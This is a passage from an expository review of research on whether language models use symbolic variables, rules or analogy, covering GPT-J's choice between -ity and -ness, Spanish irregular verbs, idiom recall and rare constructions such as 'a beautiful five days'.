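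They also changed single parts of a problem by subtracting one role-filler product and adding another. When they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the answer should have changed from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. They could also keep a word and change its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could make the model proceed as if the economists were the polite ones, and this worked 98% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked less often, at 89.2%. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Since the edits changed the output in the predicted way, GPT-OSS must use this structure or something very close to it.

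Some of the structure was spread across the vectors of multiple words. Editing the vectors at a word's own position was usually enough to change the word, but changing its role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other words.

A network might get the same results by storing "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some combinations, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on those combinations. It did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This is good evidence that the networks represent a word in much the same way in different roles.

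But the networks had been trained on these combinations, and only the formula was missing them, so the test doesn't show that a network can put a word into a role for the first time. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" occurred only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly representations only for combinations that occur in it. If so, the subject role is not yet an open variable in Jackendoff's sense, because it doesn't accept every noun.

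McCoy and colleagues believe their results favour Smolensky's view that networks are only approximately symbolic. They point out that the edits worked only about nine times in ten, but some of the failures could come from errors in the fitted formula rather than from the model. Their better evidence comes from the full stops. For complex sentences, the reconstructing network was right 71% of the time when given vectors from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% of the time when given the formula's imitations of them. It had learned only from the real vectors, so it must have picked up a regular structure that those vectors contain in a noisy form. This fits an approximate symbol system, though a defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could still call the noise a detail of implementation.

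The method also has limits. All the main vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the fitted formula, so researchers can't use a good fit to tell them apart or to learn how the network computes its vectors. They also have to guess the roles in advance. And a short program could do every task without needing a list of exceptions, which is not true of the English past tense.

### Attention heads that handle variables

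Other researchers have studied how a model processes variables, focusing on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama3-70B a task based on the one Marcus used with infants. They showed the model two examples of a pattern of arbitrary words, such as ABA or ABB, and had it complete a third. It was right 95% of the time.

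Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that carry out most of this computation. Suppose the examples are "ga na ga" and "li ti li", followed by "wo fe". Heads in the early layers compare the third item of each example with the first two and mark it as a repeat of the first. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict that the next item will also repeat the first. Heads in the later layers then look up the first item of the unfinished example, which is "wo".

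To check this, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which an example ended with the same word, but that word repeated the example's first item in one prompt and its second item in the other. Copying the output of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Removing the most important heads in any group soon reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while removing the least important heads from the same layers did so only when hardly any were left. The model therefore uses these heads, but their output also carries some information about the particular words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract.

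In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière followed a small transformer throughout training. It read 17-line programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and had to give the value of a variable such as z. At first it guessed numbers, with about 12% accuracy. It then learned to pick the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Much later it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy passed 99.9%.

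Wu and colleagues traced the value by changing the 8 to another number and copying the resulting activity, one position at a time, into a run of the original program. The copied activity changed the answer at successive steps along the chain, and particular heads carried the value from each step to the next. The finished network still used the old shortcut, often sending the answer straight to the output when it was on the first line. It also had a general procedure for variables, which overrode the shortcut when necessary.

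Whether a network develops variables seems to depend more on its training data than on its design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They calculated the average difference in activity between the two patterns at the third word and added it to the activity for a new problem. If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one for the other pattern. The answer almost never switched after training on 200 different examples, but it always did after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it switched 5% of the time after training on two patterns and 95% of the time after training on ten.

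A network could perform well without using variables. In one condition, each word appeared in training only as A or only as B. The networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, yet the intervention almost never switched their answers. Those with a vocabulary of 100 words also failed when the words exchanged roles. With small vocabularies, however, networks that had already mastered the task sometimes developed variables after much more training. Such a delay also occurs in networks learning modular addition.

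Li and Webb got similar results from simple networks without attention heads, the kind that Marcus and Jackendoff had doubted could handle variables. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these networks performed perfectly even when every word appeared in a role it had never had in training. This resembles Marcus's problem of copying a 1 into a position that had always held a 0, where nothing had trained the connections needed. Li and Webb's task was easier in that respect because each word was a list of numbers, so other words had already trained the connections it needed in its new role.

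These results weaken the claim that a network must have variables built in before it can use them. But Fodor and Pylyshyn can still reply that human thought is always systematic, while the same network can end up systematic or not depending on its training data. A connectionist would have to show that people's experience is varied enough to always make them systematic, or that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn believe.

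## Whether language models form regular words by rule or by analogy

English word endings have many exceptions, unlike the tasks in which researchers have found networks using variables, such as completing "wo fe" to match the pattern of "ga na ga". A language model that learns these endings from ordinary text could rely on variables, remembered words or both. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that the language model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns by analogy, even where the pattern is completely regular.

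### Why regular patterns can't decide the question

As with "wugs", a rule and analogy would both turn the invented adjective "friquish" into "friquishness", since "selfish", "foolish" and "childish" all take -ness. Hofmann and colleagues point out that most earlier studies tested very regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement. Success on these patterns shows only that a model behaves as if it had a rule.

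They therefore chose a less regular part of English, the forming of nouns from adjectives with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able strongly prefer -ity ("available, availability") and adjectives in -ish take -ness. Those in -ive and -ous vary, giving "sensitivity" but "attractiveness", and "curiosity" but "seriousness". The Pile, GPT-J's training data, contains 4,508 different nouns in -ivity and 2,438 in -iveness. For adjectives in -ous, -ness is more common, with 2,450 nouns compared with 1,372 in -ity. For -ive and -ous adjectives, a general rule and the most similar examples can favour different endings.

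### One program with rules and one with examples

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-J with two much simpler programs that learn from the same words. One is Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner, which learns rules. It starts with a separate rule for every pair of words in its vocabulary, then compares the rules and keeps what they share. *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English*, by Rácz, Beckner and colleagues, illustrates this with irregular verbs. Given "ring, rang" and "stink, stank", the program forms a rule that changes the vowel before an "ng" sound. Adding "swim, swam" widens the rule to cover any nasal consonant, such as "m" or "n".

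The program scores each rule by the share of matching words that follow it, so exceptions such as "blink" lower the score of the vowel rule. It also lowers the scores of rules based on few words, since a rule that holds for three words out of three may do so by chance. For a new word, it applies only the matching rule with the highest score.

The other program, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed it to explain how people sort things into categories. It stores every example and compares a new word with all of them. The support for an ending, such as -ness, is the total similarity between the new word $i$ and all the stored words $j$ that take this ending:

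$$S_{i,\text{-ness}}=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{-ness}} f_j\,e^{-(d_{ij}/s)^p}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two words, which is small if they sound alike. The constants $s$ and $p$ determine how quickly similarity falls with distance, and Rácz and colleagues set them to 0.3 and 1. The value of $f_j$ is 1 for every word if the program counts types, or the number of times the word occurs in the training text if it counts tokens.

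The choice between counting types and counting tokens can reverse the result. Suppose an invented adjective has one close neighbour that takes -ness, at a distance of 0.3, and three more distant neighbours that take -ity, each at 0.6. The close neighbour contributes $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and the others contribute $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, each. If each type counts once, -ity has a slightly higher total than -ness, 0.41 to 0.37. But if the noun in -ness occurs 1,500 times and the nouns in -ity occur 100 times each, the totals by tokens are about 552 for -ness and 41 for -ity.

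Something similar happens with "pepulative", one of the invented adjectives in the study. The best-scoring rule that matches it adds -ity after -tive, so the rule program produces "pepulativity" whether it counts types or tokens. Among adjectives that end in -lative, the example program finds 88 with nouns in -ity and 27 with nouns in -ness, so it also produces "pepulativity" when it counts types. But several of the adjectives closest to "pepulative" have common nouns in -ness. For example, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" 26 times. The example program therefore produces "pepulativeness" when it counts tokens, and so does GPT-J.

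### What GPT-J chose

GPT-J appeared in 2021 and has about six billion weights. Hofmann and colleagues used it because its training text, the Pile, is public, which let them train the two programs on the same vocabulary. They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings, such as "tegornable", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither the adjectives nor the two possible nouns for each occur in the Pile. They used 12 prompts, ranging from the single word "Noun" to an instruction to turn the adjective into a noun, and recorded which of the two nouns GPT-J assigned the higher probability.

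The table shows how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over the prompts.

| Adjective ending | Rules, by types | Rules, by tokens | Examples, by types | Examples, by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The scores for the two regular endings are identical because every version of both programs always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J always chose -ness after -ish except when it produced "turgeishity" and "prienishity", both in response to the same prompt.

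For the two variable endings, -ive and -ous, the example program that counted tokens came closest to GPT-J. Each ending was tested with 50 adjectives and 12 prompts, which makes 600 choices. For -ous, this program predicted about 422 choices and the best rule program about 394, and its lead over every other version was statistically significant. For -ive, it predicted about 413 and the rule program that counted tokens about 397, which was not a significant difference. The evidence that GPT-J relies more on analogy than on rules therefore comes mostly from the 50 adjectives in -ous.

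The example program's lead depends on word frequency as well as analogy, since it appears only when that program gives common words more weight. When both programs counted each distinct word once, the rule program matched GPT-J better for both endings. Even the best program failed to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices. Some of these misses may be unavoidable, because GPT-J's answers varied with the prompt while each program gave a single answer for each adjective.

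The comparison also depends on which rule program is used. This one applies only the best matching rule, so many weaker rules can't combine to outweigh it the way examples can in the other program. Pinker and Prince's proposed learner, in which rules compete and gain strength with each example, might have matched GPT-J more closely. Hofmann and colleagues didn't test such a learner or a mixture of their two programs.

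### Frequency effects on regular nouns

GPT-J might still use analogy for -ive and -ous but a rule for -ish, much as people, according to words-and-rules theory, recall irregular verbs from memory and form regular ones by rule. Tests with invented adjectives can't rule this out, so Hofmann and colleagues took 48,995 real adjectives with ten different endings and checked whether GPT-J preferred the noun that is more common in the Pile. It did for 89.5% of them. The figure was 78.8% even for -ous, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun, so GPT-J must have stored a good deal of information about individual nouns.

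The researchers then looked at adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns (for example, it contains "selfishness" but not "selfishity"). They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference between the log probabilities of the noun that occurs and the one that doesn't. They argue that if a rule builds the noun afresh each time, the noun's frequency shouldn't affect the model's confidence. But GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times than about those that occur ten times or fewer, across all ten endings and all 12 prompts.

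The effect was smaller for more regular endings. How evenly an ending's nouns were split between -ity and -ness accounted for 75% of the variation in the size of the effect. Analogy would naturally explain this. The neighbours of a rare noun in -ishness all end in -ness, so GPT-J already gives -ness a high probability and a stronger memory of the noun adds little. Some neighbours of a noun in -iveness end in -ity and others in -ness, so the memory of that noun matters more.

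Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of the ten endings. Their argument assumes that a learner with a regular rule doesn't store the rule's outputs. If that assumption is right, the results are strong evidence against words-and-rules theory as an account of GPT-J. The theory can accommodate frequency effects on regular forms that have an irregular competitor, such as "dived" beside "dove", but nouns in -ishness have no such competitor, since the Pile contains no nouns in -ishity.

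However, a model can store a noun without using it to form new ones. Hofmann and colleagues mention the possibility that a model memorises examples but generalises only by rule, and the frequency effect doesn't exclude this. GPT-J could have stored "selfishness" because it occurred often in its training data and still apply a rule to "friquish". Training a network to predict text should lead it to store common words whether or not it could also build them, because storing them improves its predictions. The evidence for how GPT-J treats new words has to come from the invented adjectives, and the results for those in -ish fit rule and analogy equally well.

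### Whether schemas predict the same results

In Jackendoff's theory, people store many regular forms, and each use raises a stored item's resting activation. He would therefore expect a learner to be more confident about "selfishness" than about a rare noun of the same type. He can also explain why frequency matters less for regular endings. A rare noun in -ishness gets strong support from a schema with no competitor. For adjectives ending in -ive, the -ity and -ness schemas compete, so a strong memory of the particular noun can determine which ending the learner chooses. The frequency effects are therefore not evidence against schemas.

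"Pepulative" is harder to explain, because a single schema with an open variable should treat all adjectives in -ive alike. Jackendoff could reply that memory also contains narrower schemas, such as one for nouns in -lativeness, and that frequent use of "manipulativeness" strengthens this schema along with the word. Token frequency would then affect new words too. This reply is reasonable, but the theory doesn't specify which narrow schemas a learner forms or how much each use strengthens them. It therefore makes no definite prediction for 50 adjectives in -ive, so the table could not have included it.

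If researchers could weaken GPT-J's memory of "manipulativeness" and a few similar nouns, that could help show whether it chooses -ness for "pepulative" by analogy. If it does, it should switch to -ity. If it has a separate schema for -lativeness, it might still prefer -ness.

The study also can't show that GPT-J compares a new word with a list of old ones. Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy*, note that programs based on stored examples and connectionist networks can be equivalent even in how they process an input. In a network of the kind McClelland describes, training on "manipulativeness" changes weights that the network also uses for "pepulative", so a frequent noun would influence similar new words without being stored separately. For GPT-J, "analogy" describes how its choices depend on similar words, and several mechanisms could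 produce that dependence.

### Why people count types and GPT-J counts tokens

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives, with 11 people judging each adjective. They gave GPT-4, a larger model from 2023, the same choices. The next table shows how often each program or model agreed with the majority of the judges.

| Adjective ending | Rules, by types | Rules, by tokens | Examples, by types | Examples, by tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
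|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% | 63.2% | 44% |
| -ous | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% | 50.3% | 40% |

Both programs predicted people's choices better when they counted each distinct word once, which agrees with earlier research on how people extend patterns. Someone who has heard "manipulativeness" a thousand times seems to treat it as one example of -ness, while in GPT-J every repetition adds to the word's influence.

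A network trained on running text probably depends to some extent on token frequency, because it adjusts its weights every time a word occurs. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) describes a similar effect in small networks that learned words from texts the novelist Thomas Mann had read. Networks trained on each word as often as it occurred recognised far fewer different words than networks that learned the whole vocabulary thoroughly, but they still recognised a large share of the words in running text because they had learned the common ones well. The amount of text may also matter. Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted models' accuracy on plurals of invented words better than its grammatical complexity did, perhaps because larger communities produce more text to learn from.

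Hofmann and colleagues argue that GPT-J lacks a vocabulary organised by types. As further evidence, they compared 2,835 rare words that people had rated for familiarity. People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts, but GPT-J gave words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than words without them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-J's probability estimates how likely a word is to occur, and a rare word is unlikely to occur even if its parts are familiar.

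GPT-4's low scores are weak evidence that newer and larger models might depend even more on token frequency. Tossing a coin for each of 50 adjectives would often give agreement as low as 40% or 44%, so the scores show only that GPT-4's choices didn't follow the judges' preferences. According to the supporting data for *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, programs that counted tokens predicted GPT-4's choices well for -ous (76% for the program using rules and 80% for the one using examples), but no version predicted more than half of its choices for -ive. The researchers also tested the two models slightly differently. They had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they had to ask it directly which noun it preferred.

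The judges also did not share a clear standard. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.899 for -ish but only 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous. Thirteen judges preferred -ity for most adjectives in -ous, and nine preferred -ness. All had a university education, while much of the Pile comes from the web. Still, the example program's 76% for -ive is well above chance, so the majority choices must contain some pattern that GPT-4 missed.

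People may not rely on analogy alone either. Albright and Hayes rejected a purely analogical program partly because a single very similar word could lead it to produce an implausible past tense. But when Rácz and colleagues had about 100 Americans choose between regular and irregular past tenses for 316 invented verbs, the example program predicted their choices better overall (a correlation of 0.50, against 0.39 for the rule program). It did well on verbs such as "vurt" and "slurt", for which "hurt" is the only irregular model. The rule program did better on verbs like "quine", which people made regular despite "shine, shone", and the two programs together predicted people's choices better than the example program alone.

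*Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy*, a later study by the same group, separated the two more clearly. People chose past tenses for invented verbs, then played a word game with an automated partner that favoured certain forms. Both programs helped explain people's preferences before the game. Only the example program could explain how those preferences shifted afterwards, which suggests that people had stored the partner's verbs and generalised from them. If people combine general patterns with recent examples, asking which of two pure programs fits better may be the wrong test for language models as well.

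### An irregular pattern in Spanish

A group of irregular Spanish verbs allows a different comparison between people and networks. The stem "salg-" appears in "salgo" ("I leave") and throughout the present subjunctive, which is used after phrases such as "it is necessary that". The other present-tense forms have the stem "sal-", as in "sales" ("you leave"). Linguists call such verbs L-shaped because the forms with the altered stem make an L in a table of verb forms. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern, and neither sound nor meaning obviously explains why these particular forms share a stem.

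Andrew Nevins, Cilene Rodrigues and Kevin Tang tested whether 107 Spanish speakers would extend the L-shaped pattern to invented verbs. Participants saw two forms of a verb, such as "llutes" ("you" do it) and "lluso" ("I" do it), and had to supply a third, such as the subjunctive for "you". In this example, the pattern requires the stem of "lluso". Speakers used the required stem in only 33% of their answers.

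In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) gave the same verbs to small transformers trained only on Spanish verb forms. L-shaped verbs made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the training data. The networks produced the required stem 43 to 49% of the time, and did best with the most realistic proportion, 10%. People preferred the regular alternative for every invented verb, while the networks showed little overall preference.

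The networks trained with 10% or 50% L-shaped verbs were also more likely to use the irregular stem when the invented verb resembled a real L-shaped one, as analogy predicts. People showed no reliable effect of this kind, but the analysis included only about 750 of their answers, compared with about 8,000 from each group of networks, so it could have missed a small effect. The paper also reports that networks used irregular forms more often as these became more common in training. This trend holds when the results are averaged over the trained networks but almost disappears when they are averaged over the verbs.

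A related study, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026), gives clearer evidence about frequency. It tested five transformer designs on real verbs that were missing from the training data. When 90% of the training verbs were L-shaped, every design got 88 to 90% of the forms of L-shaped verbs right but only 24 to 29% of the forms of regular ones. Pinker argued from the German plural that a regular ending can be the default even if it is rare. The regular pattern was not the default in these networks, which did badly on whichever pattern was rarer.

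When 10% of their training verbs were L-shaped, three of the designs used the altered stem in 79 to 88% of the invented verbs' subjunctive forms, but in at most 4% of first-person forms like "lluso". People used it more often in first-person forms (37%) than in subjunctives (27 to 29%). The networks seem to have learned something close to a rule, "use the altered stem in the subjunctive", which is simpler than the real pattern. Analogy with whole verbs doesn't easily explain this, because every real L-shaped verb has the altered stem in the first person too.

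The invented verbs alternate between consonants such as "s" and "t" in a way that no real Spanish verb does, so Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues couldn't fully separate trouble with the L-shape from trouble with unfamiliar sounds. People also saw the verbs in sentences, while the networks saw only the forms. The networks learned from lists of verbs, so they are better evidence of what transformers can learn than of what large language models do with Spanish.

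### Tests on newer models and other patterns

Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison from word endings to sentences. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and several models an invented verb using only active sentences, such as "The ... has always blorked the ...". They tested whether each could put the right nouns into the passive, "The ... has always been blorked by the ...". In one experiment, the subjects were always white things and the objects always red things, a combination that fits no English verb. People did about as well with the passive as with the active. All the models did worse, including Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, which are newer than GPT-J. The models succeeded only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, with people as subjects and drinks as objects, as with "sip".

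This is what we would expect from analogy with known verbs, and people's success suggests a general link between active and passive sentences. But the researchers taught the models the verb by adjusting their weights on active sentences alone. That may have trained the models to expect red things after "blorked" wherever it occurs, which would cause errors in passive sentences even if they had a general link. The models were also small, with at most about three billion weights.

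*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) also used invented words, and found that models can interpret a new word in an unexpected pattern but don't avoid combinations that speakers avoid. For example, English speakers say "the child who is asleep" instead of "the asleep child", apparently because they have always heard the first form. Extending patterns too freely is the opposite problem from staying close to examples, so a preference for analogy over rules may not explain both findings.

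Evidence from phrases suggests that language models don't rely on analogy alone. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) studied how people and models interpret unfamiliar adjective-noun combinations. The researchers built a program that judged new combinations by analogy with common ones. The program did worse than the best language model, and the two tended to succeed and fail on different phrases. The model must therefore sometimes have used something other than this kind of analogy. One plausible alternative is that it combined the meanings of the two words.

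These results make it risky to generalise from GPT-J's nouns to language models as a whole. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) does this when it suggests that a transformer's fundamental computation is analogical pattern matching. For example, it attributes GPT-J's choice of "friquishness" to the similarity between "friquish" and words like "selfish". But the rule program and the example program made identical predictions for some adjectives, including "friquish".

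## Whether language models hold idioms and grammatical patterns in the same way

The meaning of "kick the bucket" can't be worked out from its individual words, so a language model that interprets the phrase correctly must have memorised it. Idioms, unlike invented words such as "friquish", therefore give researchers a fairly clear case of memorisation to compare with grammar.

Three of the four positions lead to different predictions about this comparison. If words-and-rules theory is correct, it should be possible to damage idioms without damaging general patterns, and vice versa. Connectionists expect no boundary between memory and grammar, only a gradual difference in which a pattern depends less on weights of its own the more it has in common with other patterns. If Jackendoff is right that idioms, half-open phrases such as "take NP to task" and general patterns share one format, a model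 should handle the fixed parts of all of them in much the same way. Smolensky's position concerns how a network codes a variable, so it leads to no separate prediction here.

### How models recall idioms

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the idiom, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They left out phrases like "boys will be boys", in which the earlier words make the last one easy to guess. The medium-sized version of GPT-2 completed 364 of the idioms correctly.

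To see how these predictions developed, the researchers converted the model's activity at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In idioms the model had memorized, the right word rose from a rank of about 6,000 to nearly first while its probability stayed close to zero. Its probability then rose steeply to more than 0.6. In ordinary Wikipedia text and in idioms the model hadn't memorized, these two phases were much less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2.

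Haviv and colleagues then switched off most of the hidden units in one to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this to the first layer changed the model's answer for all 100 idioms they tried. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers, and switching off units in the upper layers rarely changed the answer. The model recalled memorised facts, such as a person's native language, in the same two phases as idioms.

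This is good evidence that recall depends on the early layers, but it doesn't show that recall differs from grammar. The idioms had one possible ending and most of the Wikipedia passages had many, so the two phases might occur in any high-confidence prediction, whether or not it involves recall. A better comparison would include grammatical patterns with only one likely continuation, such as "neither tea", where the likely next word is "nor".

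In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly Llama-3.2-1B's predictions reflected each meaning of an idiom. They gave the model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", built from 245 idioms that also make sense literally. For each idiom, they chose twenty next words that suit the figurative reading (such as "old" or "sick") and twenty that suit the literal one (such as "angry" or "mad"), then added up the probabilities in each set.

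When they replaced the output of the second layer's attention heads with its average over all the sentences, the total for the figurative words fell by 0.30 and the total for the literal words rose by 0.16. Similar changes beyond the first four layers had little effect. They also copied the activity of the early hidden units and the twenty most important heads from the idiom sentence into "He would kick the container because he was so". This raised the figurative total by 0.17 on average and lowered the literal total by 0.29, while copying activity from random parts changed each total by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6.

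The model also kept the literal reading. The word after the idiom, "because", mainly carried the figurative reading, while a more direct route from the idiom to the end of the sentence mainly carried the literal one. The model retrieved the figurative meaning even when an earlier sentence favoured the literal one. In those contexts, disabling the second layer's hidden units still lowered the figurative total by 0.33. Attention heads in later layers then shifted the balance towards the reading that fitted the context. Oh and colleagues found similar early retrieval and competing routes in three other models.

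These results resemble Pinker's account of "held", except that here memory only weakens the competing literal reading instead of stopping it. Part of the rise in the literal total could come from the fact that all the probabilities must add up to 1, so a fall in one set leaves more for other words. Connectionists would expect this kind of partial competition. It also fits Jackendoff's view that "chew the fat" has a meaning of its own but is still an ordinary verb phrase.

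### One mechanism, separate idioms

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examines whether different idioms use the same parts of a model. In Google's Gemma 2-2B, the activity at the end of "That was a piece of cake" quickly comes to resemble the activity at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4 (counting from 0), the similarity is about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. For "a slice of cake" and similar phrases, the similarity stays below 0.45.

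Gomes then replaced as much of the model's activity as possible with activity from altered phrases like "a slice of cake", keeping only the connections necessary for the figurative meaning. For eight idioms, the important exchange of information between words took place mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in the next few layers. Almost all of this processing occurred at the idiom's last word, where the model had enough context to identify the phrase.

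A few attention heads recurred across idioms. One head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms, and replacing its contribution lowered the similarity to the figurative meaning by 0.09 to 0.20. An attention head weights earlier words by comparing a list of numbers from the current word, called a query, with a list from each earlier word, called a key. In this head, the link between words was specific to each idiom. "Bucket" scored 72 with "kicked" but only 10 with "missed" and 22 with "faced", while "boat" scored 70 with "missed" and "music" scored 81 with "faced". If idioms shared a general signal, "bucket" should have matched all three verbs.

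Jackendoff would expect something like this, since he treats idioms as separate entries in a common format, but so would Pinker and anyone else who thinks idioms are stored in an associative memory. The result would favour Jackendoff only if the same head also handled patterns with open slots, which Gomes leaves to future work. Two other heads involved in "kicked the bucket" seem to respond to "the" followed by any noun, so the model may recognise the idiom partly through an ordinary grammatical pattern. Gomes inferred what these two heads respond to from their connections and did not test them on other phrases.

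Models may also understand some idioms without having memorised them. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), models did notably better on idioms they had memorised, but some did well on Chinese idioms they had not memorised, perhaps by using the meanings of the words or the context.

### Words and phrases as single units

Like idioms, many ordinary words reach a model in pieces whose meanings don't add up to the meaning of the whole. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to identify a token and its neighbours from the model's activity. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of a long word or a name, but not at other tokens. They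 suggest that the model replaces information about the pieces with a representation of the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues turned this loss of information into a score and searched 500 Wikipedia articles for other sequences that the model might treat as units. The list for Llama-3-8b included "thank you for your understanding" and "by per capita income". Anyone could build these phrases from their words, so if the model really stores them, its memory is as redundant as Jackendoff believes human memory is. But the method is too unreliable to show that the model stores them. It found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, and only 5% of the sequences it listed for Llama-3-8b were words or names. They mention "break a leg" as an example of a stored unit, but their main tests used words and names, not idioms.

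Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later gave stronger evidence in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, because they intervened in the models. They found two groups of attention heads that copy text from earlier in a prompt. One group copies the next token, whatever it is. The other attends ahead to the end of a multi-token word and copies the word's meaning. When the researchers moved the output of 80 of the meaning heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt to a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

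Disabling the token heads in Llama-2-7b stopped it copying random tokens, but it could still translate words and copy English ones. Disabling the meaning heads made it worse at translating and finding synonyms, but not at copying random tokens. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines".

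This is close to the pattern words-and-rules theory predicts. The token route performs Marcus's copying operation, f(x) = x, while the other route works best with words the model knows. Familiar words can take either route, so the model can still copy English when one is damaged. But the routes are not completely separate, since some heads seem to do both jobs. The results for another model, Pythia-6.9b, were also less clear-cut. Both routes carry words already in the prompt, so their independence doesn't show that a model stores idioms separately from grammar.

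### Learning a rare pattern without examples

Phrases such as "a beautiful five days in Texas" fall between idioms and general patterns. The pattern is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. It has open slots for the adjective, number and noun, but not every word fits. For example, people reject "a blue five pencils". *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested whether a model needs examples of the pattern to learn it.

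Researchers trained small transformers on 100 million words, roughly a human-scale amount, in which they had found 2,448 sentences with phrases like "a beautiful five days". They then tested the models on new phrases of this kind, comparing each with four faulty versions, including one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and one without the article. An answer counted as correct only if the model scored the right form higher than all four, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. The models were right about 70% of the time. When the researchers trained new models without the 2,448 sentences, accuracy fell to 47%, still far above chance.

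The search could have missed some examples, so the researchers simulated this by replacing 300 of the sentences with ones in an ungrammatical word order. So few examples hardly affected how well the models learned that order. The models also did not learn just any order. Those trained on phrases like "five beautiful a days" in place of the real pattern scored only 37% on that order, lower than other models scored on the real pattern without having seen it.

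The models seem to have relied on related patterns that share the rare pattern's unusual treatment of plurals. English also combines "a" with a plural in "a few days", and treats a plural amount as singular in "six months is a long time". Removing such sentences from the training data as well made new instances of the rare pattern considerably less probable. Removing a larger number of unrelated sentences had a smaller effect. Phrases like "the beautiful five days" look more similar to the rare pattern, but removing them made almost no difference.

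Connectionists can explain this easily, since training on "a few days" changes weights that the model also uses to process "a beautiful five days". Jackendoff can explain it by links between schemas. But in the account of learning he favours, a child stores instances of a pattern before forming a schema for it, and these models had no instances of the new pattern to store. He would have to say that the models built it out of other schemas.

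Jackendoff and Audring leave partly unexplained what makes a slot open. In a further experiment, Misra and Mahowald divided the examples into two halves of 1,224 sentences, one with widely varied words in the slots and one with the same words recurring. Models trained on the varied half gave new instances higher probabilities, except when only the numbers varied. Training on many different words in a slot therefore helps a model extend the pattern, even when the number of examples stays the same. The improvement was a matter of degree, with no sign of a slot switching from closed to open.

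### What related constructions share

Removing training data shows what a model learned from, but not where or how it holds what it learned. To study this, researchers have used filler-gap sentences such as "What did the cat chase?", in which "what" (the filler) is understood as if it came after "chase" (the gap). The same relation occurs in several constructions, including a rarer one that linguists call topicalisation, as in "That mouse, the cat chased".

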